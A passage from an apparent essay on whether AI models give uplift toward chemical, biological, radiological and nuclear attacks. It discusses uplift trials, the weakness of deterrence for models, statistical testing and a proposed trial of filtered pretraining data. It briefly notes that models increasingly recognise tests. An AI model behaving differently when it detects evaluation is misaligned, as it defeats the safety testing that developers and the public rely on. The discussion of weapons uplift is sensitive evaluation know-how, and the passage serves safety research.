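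Other recent work is mixed. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) finds that models do relatively badly on laboratory questions that depend on an expert's sense of the best approach. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had people with a little relevant education write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, with and without a model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had used the model. The model's instructions sometimes matched an expert teacher's in quality, but even an expert-level answer adds little if the user could have found an equivalent one online, and the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological scenarios.

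All of these trials tested beginners, and there seem to be no laboratory trials of people with some training. A model may help trained people more, because they can spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question. The users whom Anthropic blocked were scientists. The need for tacit knowledge is a weak defence against this group, because they already have much of it.

### Nothing to lose

A pharmacist who sells poison to a murderer can lose their licence, career and freedom. Threats like these help restrain people in human professions, even in cases nobody anticipated and decades after training ends. Britain's law on terrorist material relies on them almost entirely.

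A model has no licence or career to lose, and no court can imprison it. Penalties during training are a poor substitute because they change what the model tends to do but aren't a threat it will weigh when it has a new opportunity to misbehave. A developer can fix the problem by withdrawing a model that misbehaves, but the prospect of withdrawal won't deter the model unless it cares about being withdrawn.

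The law can still deter the people around the model. A user who has proved their identity and knows the company keeps logs has roughly as much to lose as a pharmacist's customer. Someone who runs a retrained model on their own computer has much less reason to worry, because no supplier, teacher or colleague sees what they ask. Companies can face penalties too, but Gounder notes that Anthropic acted in its five cases without any law requiring it to.

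Deterrence has limits with people as well. It didn't stop Aum, whose leaders expected the world to end. According to an analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker but mostly can't block a government, which other governments have to deter. If so, a model's knowledge matters most when the attacker is an individual or small group, and these attackers are also the hardest to identify in advance.

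### What is easier with a model

Some of the differences help the developer. A toxicologist can't forget a poison on request, but a developer that plans ahead can put dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model.

A developer can also test a model far more often than anyone can test a person. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below about 3/n (with 95% confidence). A doctor who treats 200 patients without a serious error could still have an error rate of 1.5%. A model that passes 100,000 tests probably has a failure rate below 0.003%, which would reduce the seven weekly failures in the earlier example to at most one every five weeks. The developer can also repeat a test with one detail changed, such as the user's stated job, and the model won't remember the first version.

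That calculation holds only if the tests resemble what attackers do, and attackers look for whatever the testers missed. Another problem is that models are getting better at recognising tests. Trainees also behave better when a supervisor is in the room, but a developer, unlike a hospital, can replay real conversations with personal details removed, so that little marks them as a test.

The most useful advantage of a model is that developers can train it twice, once with the dangerous material and once without. They have done this to measure what filtered models know, but apparently not what people can do with those models. Hong's trial compared models with the internet. To test the effect of filtering pretraining data, researchers would give one group of novices a filtered model and another group an unfiltered but otherwise identical one, provide both with the same search tools, and compare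 how the groups perform in the laboratory.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 12% of people succeeded with the unfiltered model and 6% with the filtered one, the researchers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer people if they chose easier tasks or counted the steps each person completed. They would also have to work quickly, because new models came out even during Hong's eight-week study.
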